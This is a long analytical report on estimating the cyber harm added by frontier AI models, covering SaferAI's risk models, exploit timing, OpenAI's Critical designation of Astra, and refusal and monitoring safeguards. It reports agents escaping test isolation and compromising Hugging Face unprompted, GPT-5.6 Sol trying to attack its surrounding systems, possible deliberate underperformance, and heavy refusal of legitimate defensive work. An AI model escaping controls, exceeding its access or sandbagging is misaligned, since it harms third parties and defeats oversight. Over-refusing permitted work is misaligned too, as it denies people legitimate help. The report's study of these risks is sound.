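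A test score helps estimate the chance of success, but usually only part of it. For example, Mythos Preview's success on 18 of 41 browser flaws (44%) helps estimate whether an attacker can get a working exploit. The attacker must also reach a vulnerable machine, avoid detection and get something of value out. Because the chances of these steps multiply, using that benchmark score as $P$ in the formula would greatly overstate the harm.

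### SaferAI's nine models

Murray and colleagues built nine models of this kind in a 2025 project of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state's spies stealing secrets. For each scenario, the researchers calculated the number of attempts from the number of attackers and the attempts each makes. They also divided the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Their baseline assumes that attackers get no real benefit from AI.

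They published their working for one scenario, in which skilled gangs of about ten people use flaws in internet-facing software to put ransomware on small companies' networks. To count these gangs, they assumed that the main ransomware operations have 700 affiliates between them, then narrowed this by the share that are skilled, the share that attack small companies, and so on, until about 10 remained, with a range of 1 to 40. Each gang makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The central estimate is therefore 2,000 attempts a year, but multiplying the low ends gives 75 and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000. Both inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much. Even so, if the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the combined 90% range, which doesn't yet include any effect of AI, spans a factor of about 60.

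The inputs also depend on one another. Murray and colleagues had three estimates of attempts per gang. One, 150, was based on staff time. The other two relied on an assumed success rate of about 10%. They derived 350 from the number of successful attacks per person in past cases, and 400 from the number of paid ransoms a gang might need to keep going. If the success rate were really 5%, both of these estimates would double. Such errors partly cancel when someone multiplies attempts by the success rate to get the baseline, but not when they change the success rate alone to represent AI.

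To estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated the chance that the gang would get through a particular step with help from a model able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities that had earned security researchers rewards. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence for each. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

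A computer combined the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of yearly losses. According to SaferAI's own account, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for this one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

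In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. Amateur phishing, which needs no exploit, had the largest percentage increase. Expected losses were higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

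The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce losses, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, are a warning about the method. The simulated experts thought that current tools might mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this alone lowers an average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a distribution with mean

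$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely one. With a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, the mean is 13.5. Narrow the range to between 8 and 12 and the mean falls to 10, a drop of about a quarter, although the best guess hasn't moved. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore be an artefact.

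In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. The gap grew when the factors were multiplied together, and at some levels of ability the human experts expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The results for the other eight scenarios may well be too low for the same reason. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the AI systems they treated as the best available are now far behind the best current ones.

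A commenter on SaferAI's account argued that if attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, while defenders who are losing money will spend more on protection. A model that multiplies fixed factors misses both effects, so he would rather give experts a full description of the AI system and ask them directly about yearly damage. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a broad one lets each expert imagine a different scenario. They agreed that the fixed factors were probably the biggest drawback of their model and said they hoped to try both methods.

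The commenter seems right about the total, because an expert can at least try to allow for a reaction that the multiplication leaves out. Splitting the problem into factors is more useful for finding where people disagree. SaferAI draws a comparison with a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which was heavily criticized and whose findings the US regulator partly rejected four years later. But the study had identified seemingly minor faults as the main contributors to accident risk, and such faults led to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. SaferAI has not yet checked its own models against real incidents, so nobody knows whether they will do as well.

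### What a faster exploit is worth

For n-days, speed can add harm even if the exploit is no better than one a person would have written. Suppose that half of the machines still open to a flaw are updated every 10 days. (This rate is invented too.) The share still open $t$ days after the patch is then

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/10}$$

If an exploit is ready on day 4, about as fast as in one of the PaperCut campaigns, 76% of the machines are still vulnerable, compared with 25% on day 20. An attacker who strikes all the machines at once can therefore reach about three times as many victims with the earlier exploit.

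How much of that gain is due to the model depends on how quickly people could already write exploits. The 2020 analysis by Mandiant, in which most of the flaws studied took a month or more to exploit, suggests that the gain could be large. But Murray and colleagues quote a 2023 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, which found that exploits for certain critical flaws usually reach criminal forums within a week of the patch. If people would have had an exploit ready on day 7, when 62% of machines were still vulnerable, having one on day 4 adds only about a quarter more victims. The largest gains are likely to come from flaws that used to be too obscure or laborious for anyone to bother exploiting in the first weeks.

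In practice, updating also slows over time. Under the formula, almost no machines remain unpatched after four months, but the same British report says that 10% of devices may still lack the patch by then. If 10% of machines never get the update and the rest follow the formula, the shares still unpatched on days 4 and 20 become 78% and 33%, and the faster exploit reaches 2.4 times as many machines instead of three. Slow attackers always have some targets, as the WannaCry attack showed.

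### Are exploits the bottleneck?

Some security specialists doubt that better exploit writing will change much, because criminals already have enough ways in. Murray and colleagues cite a survey by the security company Sophos of ransomware victims with 100 to 250 employees, in which stolen passwords were the root cause of 30% of the incidents and exploited vulnerabilities were the root cause of 29%. The British agencies say criminals don't need to develop expensive zero-days when so many devices are unpatched. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, listed a flaw from 2022 among those attackers were still exploiting in August 2026. It also describes a Chinese-speaking group that broke into web servers by conventional means and used AI agents only once it was inside.

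*Cyber Superstorms*, a newsletter essay, argues that headlines about Mythos Preview finding thousands of flaws are weak evidence of risk, because attackers never use many of the flaws that exist. Exploits that people generate with AI can also be useless. Help Net Security reports that hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online after patches for two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, came out on 21 October 2026.

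SaferAI's ransomware scenario gives a rough idea of the effect of better exploits. Its baseline assumes that the gang can already get an exploit. Once the gang has found a vulnerable company, it has a 60% chance of getting in and then a 70% chance of gaining an administrator's powers. Multiplying the central estimates for all nine steps up to the encryption of files gives about a 6% chance of success. If perfect exploits made both steps certain to succeed, that chance would rise to about 15%, or 2.4 times the baseline. Any larger effect would have to come from better work at other steps, more attempts or bigger losses.

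The other side of the dispute puts most weight on the number of attempts. Google's analysts agree that the mechanics of intrusions are unchanged, but they say agents' speed and scale create a new problem for defenders. Charrier and colleagues had already seen the time between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread exploitation shrinking in 2025, at least among Chinese espionage groups. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, April 2026) predicted more attacks on known but unpatched flaws. That autumn, Google found exploit_agent, a system built for such attacks that turns patches into exploits. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns of systemic risk if AI speeds up the discovery of flaws and repairs can't keep pace, since each published patch also alerts attackers.

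Murray and colleagues cite the security company Qualys, which found public proof-of-concept code for more than 7,000 vulnerabilities in 2023 but ready-to-use attack code for only 206, less than 1% of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year. A sceptic could argue that criminals needed no more than those 206. But if they stopped there because turning a proof of concept into a dependable exploit was slow and costly, a model that does this cheaply would let them exploit thousands more flaws. In the tests on operating-system kernels, agents succeeded far more often when they started from a proof of concept, which makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

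The harm a model would add probably differs by scenario. A ransomware gang with more stolen passwords than it has time to use gains little from another exploit, and the operator of the Bissa scanner needed help sorting through 900 break-ins. Cheap exploits matter more when the target patches known flaws and protects its passwords, or when one flaw gives access to many organisations at once. The extortion group Cl0p has repeatedly used zero-days in business software to attack many organisations at once, so criminals pay for new flaws when the return is high enough.

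### What the zero-day counts show

People most often cite Google's counts of exploited zero-days as evidence that AI is already increasing attacks. Google tracked 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and the monthly count then jumped to 22 in August 2026. Help Net Security adds that disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August.

The August figure could be high without any increase in attacks, because zero-days don't turn up independently. Charrier and colleagues explain that each flaw in an exploit chain counts separately and that researchers have become better at recovering whole chains. A few such discoveries in one month would raise the total. Luck alone is a poor explanation, since a month with 22 or more would occur about three times in 100,000 if zero-days turned up independently at the 2025 average of 8 a month.

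Even if attacks did increase, the count can't show why. Better detection would also raise it, and defenders in 2026 were using AI to look for flaws, which may have led them to some attacks already under way. Companies that sell spyware to governments are another possible cause. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to these companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Investigators had linked fewer than half of that year's zero-days to any attacker, according to SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises*. Knowing who used an exploit also wouldn't establish whether a model helped write it.

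The count also leaves out exploits built from a published patch, the kind AI is most likely to have sped up. Better evidence would come from tracking, year by year, how many days pass between a patch and the first attack for a fixed class of software, and what share of recovered exploits investigators can trace to a model through logs or files. If the time to first attack fell sharply for flaws that human exploit writers used to ignore, that would be particularly hard to explain without AI.

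### Why averages hide disasters

In the invented example's original baseline, 1,000 independent attempts with a 2% success rate produce about 20 successes a year, and annual losses fall between $22 million and $58 million in about 19 years out of 20. If all 1,000 attempts instead rely on one exploit for a widely used program, which works everywhere in 2% of years and fails everywhere in the rest, the formula still gives $40 million a year. But the loss is then $2 billion in one year out of 50, on average, and zero in the others.

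If a model doubled the chance of such a year to 4%, it would add $40 million to the average, as much as the unguarded model did in the table. Insurers treat these two risks very differently because an insurer can build $40 million of steady losses into its prices, but a single $2 billion year might bankrupt it. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, frames the question in *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) as how far one year's results could differ from what the insurer expected.

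Expert estimates capture extreme outcomes poorly. Murray and colleagues asked for best guesses and plausible ranges, and they acknowledge that people find it difficult to judge extreme events intuitively. Their results still reflected such events to some extent. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' average loss was above the middle half of their own distribution because a minority of very bad outcomes pulled it up. Someone who read only the average would mistake it for the loss in a typical year.

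Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the extremes separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount. For exploits, an assessor would add scenarios in which one flaw affects many victims at once, and ask how many organisations run the program, how quickly they could update it, and what would stop working in the meantime. Dollars are also a poor measure of some of the worst outcomes. SaferAI's models measure harm in dollars for every scenario, including attacks on critical infrastructure, although the researchers recognise that such attacks can kill people. An assessor should count possible deaths separately, because a modest estimate of economic loss could otherwise hide them.

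## Comparing the findings with risk thresholds

After estimating added harm, a company still has to decide what to do about it. Companies try to decide this before a model exists, when there is no launch date to influence them, by setting capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a future model might be able to do and sets out duties that begin once a model can do it. Thresholds also avoid the least certain numbers in the harm formula, because testers can observe whether a model builds a working exploit but can only guess how many criminals will use it. However, a model can cross a threshold while adding little harm, or add a lot of harm without crossing one.

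### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model with tools reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

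OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. It also needs security controls while developing the model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

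The stricter rule makes sense because a very capable model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cyber test in which agents running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026.

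OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anterola and colleagues estimate global cyber losses at about $500 billion a year, so one severe event could cost a large part of that. None of the AI-assisted attacks on record has caused harm close to OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says its safeguards also cover smaller harms, but an assessor shouldn't assume that a model rated below High is safe.

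OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group considers the scores but isn't bound by them. It can decide that the model has crossed a risk threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper tests by experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

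### Other developers and the law

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has treated cyber capability less formally. Its 2025 versions listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing but set no threshold for them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to manage them. According to Semafor, Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

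The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to the harm formula. A model crosses the framework's cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. If rival models already offered the same help, a new model could therefore fit OpenAI's description of Critical but add too little harm to cross Google DeepMind's threshold.

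OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has three cyber tiers, and the upper two closely follow High and Critical. But its threshold for serious risk is much lower. A risk is serious if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Losses of $2 billion from a flaw in one widely used program would be twice this amount if they counted as one incident, but they would be far too small to count as severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*.

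California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed's summary, it covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and, before deploying a model, a summary of their risk assessment. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

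| Rule | Trigger | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High level | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Automated tests, with expert tests where needed | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI's Critical level | The model builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or runs novel attacks, on its own | The same, with a final judgement by company leaders | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt until standards exist |
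| EU Code of Practice | The model counts as general-purpose with systemic risk | The developer's assessment of risks, including cyber offence | The developer must reduce the risk to a level it can justify as acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, with more duties for high-revenue developers | The developer's own risk assessment | Published framework and a report before deployment |

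California's law lets developers choose the level at which a cyber risk becomes unacceptable. A company with weak thresholds could therefore comply by publishing them and keeping to them.

Courts may offer another route. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified. The court hasn't tested these claims. Because public nuisance and unfair competition are general law, the suit doesn't seem to depend on which threshold a model had crossed.

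### How Astra became Critical and still reached the public

In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra, then unreleased, indicated significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that these results and experts' assessments led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

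On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs.

The Critical threshold and the Hugging Face incident probably both contributed to OpenAI's response. OpenAI later dated the two-week pause to the aftermath of the incident, in which Astra played no part, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as calling its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also reports that OpenAI had by then determined that Astra was Critical, whereas OpenAI's post of the same day mentions only preliminary evidence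 that it might be.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and designated Astra Critical on 1 September. It did not say which clause Astra had met. It said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to use them "without a person guiding each step". That matches the first clause, on zero-day exploits. The main evidence, Astra's new exploit chains in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, also fits that clause. The announcement does not describe a novel attack on a defended organisation, which the second clause would require.

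It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule on development. The framework requires a halt until Critical standards exist, but some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August under the new controls. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet designated the model as Critical, and that the halt applies only until it has specified the standards, which it was doing. Outsiders can't easily check the second answer, because OpenAI described the new controls in some detail and set goals for them but did not publish what they must achieve to meet a Critical standard rather than a High one.

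OpenAI could release Astra because a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but doesn't forbid deployment. It had to address misuse by malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. To counter misuse, it relied on stronger refusals, monitoring and limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. To counter unauthorised actions, it relied on training and on monitors that can stop a task. It also cited tests with very hard exploit tasks, in which a model could try to compromise the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

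### Hard cases in the wording

OpenAI does not say how many hardened systems count as "many". Its published expert tests of Astra covered only one browser and one operating system, though a flaw in either could expose a huge number of machines. Astra succeeded against both, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 34% to 100% for its success rate. If the two products were typical, which nobody has shown, Astra could probably break at least a third of all hardened systems, which would surely count as many.

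Later evidence covers more vulnerabilities but still only a narrow range of systems. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* describes a model built to find and exploit flaws. According to OpenAI, its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, and the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux exploits are better evidence about critical systems than a browser exploit is, because so much important infrastructure runs on Linux. They are still weak evidence about industrial controllers or military networks, and "helped" does not specify how much of the work people did.

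The phrase "all severity levels" is also awkward because, read literally, it would exclude a model that built only the most dangerous exploits. The sensible reading is that the model's exploits must include the most severe kind. OpenAI's short explanation of the designation omits both "critical" and "all severity levels", though the same announcement gives the full clause further down.

The condition "without human intervention" excludes some very serious results. XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, to build a full exploit chain against Chrome. A researcher chose the target and decided which pieces to join, but this would not have made the malicious page any safer to open. The condition is still useful for estimating how many attackers could do the same, because few criminals have a researcher that skilled and most would need a model that can work alone.

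The phrase also needs a rule for small amounts of help. Choosing the target and writing the first prompt can't count as intervention, or no model would qualify, but correcting the agent's reasoning on the third day probably should count. OpenAI's explanation, "without a person guiding each step", is looser than the framework, since it would allow someone to correct the agent every few hours. Testers can avoid having to decide what counts by logging each intervention and reporting what the model achieved with no help, with a novice's help and with an expert's help.

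A model that produces a working exploit only once in a hundred tries should still count under OpenAI's first clause if it can repeat that success on many systems. The clause uses the word "can" and gives no success rate, and OpenAI means its tests to approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract. If each try costs $100 and the tries are independent, 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one working exploit, and 300 give a 95% chance for $30,000. A spy agency or a successful ransomware gang could easily pay that.

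This holds only if a program can pick out the one exploit that works. If an expert had to read 300 plausible reports to find it, the model would still be relying on human intervention. A success rate of one in a hundred should also count for much less under the second clause, which concerns carrying out an attack, because ninety-nine failed intrusions would give the defenders of a hardened network plenty of warning.

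### Ruling a level in and ruling it out

One verified exploit chain proves that a model can build one. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that it can't, because a better harness or a larger budget might have worked. Companies therefore use different tests to show that a model has a capability and to rule that capability out.

A tester can rule out a level by showing that a model fails an easier task that any model at that level should be able to do. A model that can't exploit old flaws when given the patch and a description is very unlikely to find and exploit unknown ones in a hardened system. Passing the easier task proves much less. OpenAI says some of its own tests can help rule out a threshold but can't establish that a model has reached it. Once Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark could no longer help rule out the threshold, and OpenAI needed experts and new targets to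 determine whether Astra had reached it.

Testing the dangerous task itself takes many attempts. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs

$$(1 - 0.01)^n \le 0.05$$

which means 299 failures in a row. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. At $100 a run, 299 runs cost about $30,000 for each target. If each run cost as much as XBOW's Chrome project, $40,000, the bill would be about $12 million, and even that would cover only one target, one harness and one budget per run.

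The calculation also assumes that the model is trying, but Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing. For models that might do this, the *Preparedness Framework* proposes either finding a test method that overcomes the underperformance or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Assuming a limit is safer when nobody knows whether the test method has worked.

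Because ruling a level out is so difficult, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not show otherwise. This places the burden of uncertainty on the developer and on defenders, who have to work with a more restricted model. It seems the right default when an error could contribute to a disaster. But as models reach the maximum score on more benchmarks, developers will be unable to rule out the level for more of them, and the label will become less informative about what each model can do. Readers of a designation therefore need to know whether the company has demonstrated the ability or has only failed to rule it out. With Astra, OpenAI moved from the weaker claim to the stronger one in under four weeks.

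### Self-grading and changing rules

The most obvious objection is that developers evaluate their own models. OpenAI chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and it earns more if it can release the model. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to outside testing only where it judges that a deployment warrants it and testers are available. Irregular's testing of Astra gives some independent support for the claims about the model's abilities, but Irregular did this work for OpenAI and didn't make the designation.

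In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and says they may get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and OpenAI's researchers. Most outside testers have had much less access. The four will study whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards would catch them if they didn't, but none of the published assignments is to decide whether a model has reached High or Critical in cybersecurity.

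The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo's terms indicate how independent the reports can be. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. This is better than an approval right without such disclosure, because readers would know that something was missing.

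A second complaint concerns the standard for safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The Astra case supports this. An outside auditor could confirm that OpenAI had installed a monitor, but the standard's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify a failure rate at which the auditor should object. Auditors will be much more useful once developers state in advance what result would stop a release.

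Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but Astra came before the update. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it now wants before each major training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

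These changes mostly add duties, and rules written in 2023 and 2025 were bound to need revision. The danger is that a revision could exempt a model the company is already testing from a requirement it would otherwise have to meet. A developer could guard against this by judging any model already in testing under both the old and new rules and publishing both results.

The existing framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI may do so only if it rigorously confirms the rival's release, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them. If several companies had the same clause, they could also gradually weaken their safeguards in response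 to one another, with no single change seeming to add much risk.

Shared thresholds would reduce that pressure. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed common capability limits, and that each company would have to prove its safeguards adequate before its models exceed one. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second problem would also make it a poor measure of exploit building, since much of that ability comes from long runs in which an agent tests and corrects its work. A shared cyber threshold would need a test with fresh flaws, hardened targets and an agreed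 budget, run by someone other than the developer. OpenAI has separately called for stronger public institutions to conduct evaluations before deployment, but its proposal for common limits leaves open who would enforce them.

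## Refusing harmful requests and watching long tasks

OpenAI's decision to release a Critical model depended on its safeguards, and two of the most important operate during use. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests and monitors what it does. Neither safeguard works perfectly, so developers combine several layers, each of which uses different information. All of them require the developer to control the model, so they give little protection once people can run an open-weight model themselves.

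### What each layer sees

The first layer is the model's own behaviour. During training, the developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. An agent must also avoid harmful actions, because the harm may come from a command it runs halfway through a task. OpenAI has therefore added training in simulated working environments, some built from real cybersecurity-related use, where the model learns to avoid such actions. It also trains the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. The model can use only the information available to it, such as the conversation, the files it has opened and the results from its tools. It usually has no information about who the user is or what they asked for last week.

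The next layer is a classifier, a separate model that scores text for signs of misuse. OpenAI uses two in sequence. A fast one checks whether a message concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model identifies what kind of risk the answer poses and can block the answer. This saves money because the slower model runs on only a small part of the traffic.

Other classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Because these numbers are already available, a small classifier called a probe can check them with little extra computation. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, OpenAI's system stops sending text to the user while another check determines whether to block the answer. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that adding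 probes to classifiers that read the text improved detection. Another design in the same study was about as robust as an earlier classifier and cut the extra computation by a factor of 5.4.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that review activity across conversations afterward, looking for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. If an account starts to look risky, OpenAI can apply stricter refusal rules, so that the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept. OpenAI also lets its monitors see more of that account's activity.

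The last layer is enforcement. Automated systems, and sometimes people, review accounts that pass a set level of risk. Repeated attempts to build exploit chains can count against an account even if each request looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI says it may then add monitoring, restrict the account, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban them. A business that serves many people through one account can label each person's requests so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. As the GTG-10007 case showed, a ban doesn't take back exploits the attacker has already saved.

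### Where developers draw the line

Most security work is dual use, so a general rule against hacking would stop defenders as well as criminals. OpenAI and Anthropic both divide requests by type and allow some only for users whose identity and work the company has verified.

| Type of request | OpenAI, with Astra | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a known flaw or analysing logs | Allowed | Allowed |
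| Searching for unknown flaws | Large automated searches only for checked users | Often allowed if other public models could find the flaw |
| Building exploits | Mostly for checked users | Only for checked organisations that do offensive testing |
| Attacking a system with its owner's permission | Mostly for checked users | Only for checked organisations that do offensive testing |
| The most harmful uses | Refused to everyone | Refused to everyone, including extortion and mass destruction of data |

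The table shows the default rules Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic sorts requests into four classes by comparing what attackers and defenders would gain. For example, it prohibits writing or debugging malware but treats taking malware apart to understand it as benign, even though both can start from the same file. Exploit building is classed as high-risk dual use, where the harmless and harmful versions differ mainly in who is doing the work and whether the target's owner has agreed.

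The rule on searching for vulnerabilities is harder to apply. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, while letting it find easier ones. A classifier therefore has to estimate how hard a vulnerability is to find before anyone has found it. The boundary also moves whenever a rival releases a better model, much as the baseline does in an estimate of added harm.

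Anthropic handles doubtful cases with a "safety margin", blocking some requests it believes are harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It often blocks even dual-use requests that it classes as low-risk, such as scanning systems that anyone can reach.

The rules also change over time and differ between models. Fable 5's prohibited uses include developing malware and helping it avoid detection. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and allows vetted testing organisations to develop offensive tools. An earlier page, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, said users could not apply through the programme to unblock prohibited uses such as ransomware development. Anyone who cites a company's policy as a safeguard should give its date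 and the model it applies to.

For ordinary users, the line excludes much legitimate work. OpenAI tested Astra on defensive tasks with its normal safeguards on. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit and 7.4% of those that involved red-teaming, an authorized simulated attack on a system. OpenAI intends most of this refusal, at least for now. As a result, a small company's only security engineer may be unable to confirm that a flaw is real without applying for vetted access.

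### Why long tasks are harder to check

Suppose someone asks an agent to write a program that runs on many computers, takes instructions from a central server and updates itself. This could be an ordinary tool for managing an office's machines or part of a malware framework. The requests to write the network code, fix a memory error and speed up the updates look much the same in both projects. A check that reads one message at a time may miss the harm, because it lies in the finished program and its intended use.

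A monitor that watches the whole task can see what the pieces are for and whether the agent has moved from testing a laboratory copy to contacting someone else's server. OpenAI says it assesses cyber risk across a whole operation or campaign because a user can combine individually acceptable steps from different sessions, accounts and products.

Counting suspicious requests isn't an adequate substitute for watching the whole task. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned and gave each a risk score based on the actor, the model's contribution and the possible damage. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). The spy group with the maximum score of 100 used 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group differed in how its agent linked the stages of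 an attack and decided what to do next.

This is useful evidence that a monitor should check how the steps fit together. However, Guru and colleagues designed the score themselves, and their data leave out anyone who avoided a ban by hiding the purpose of a long project. Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps or choose new targets without a person's help.

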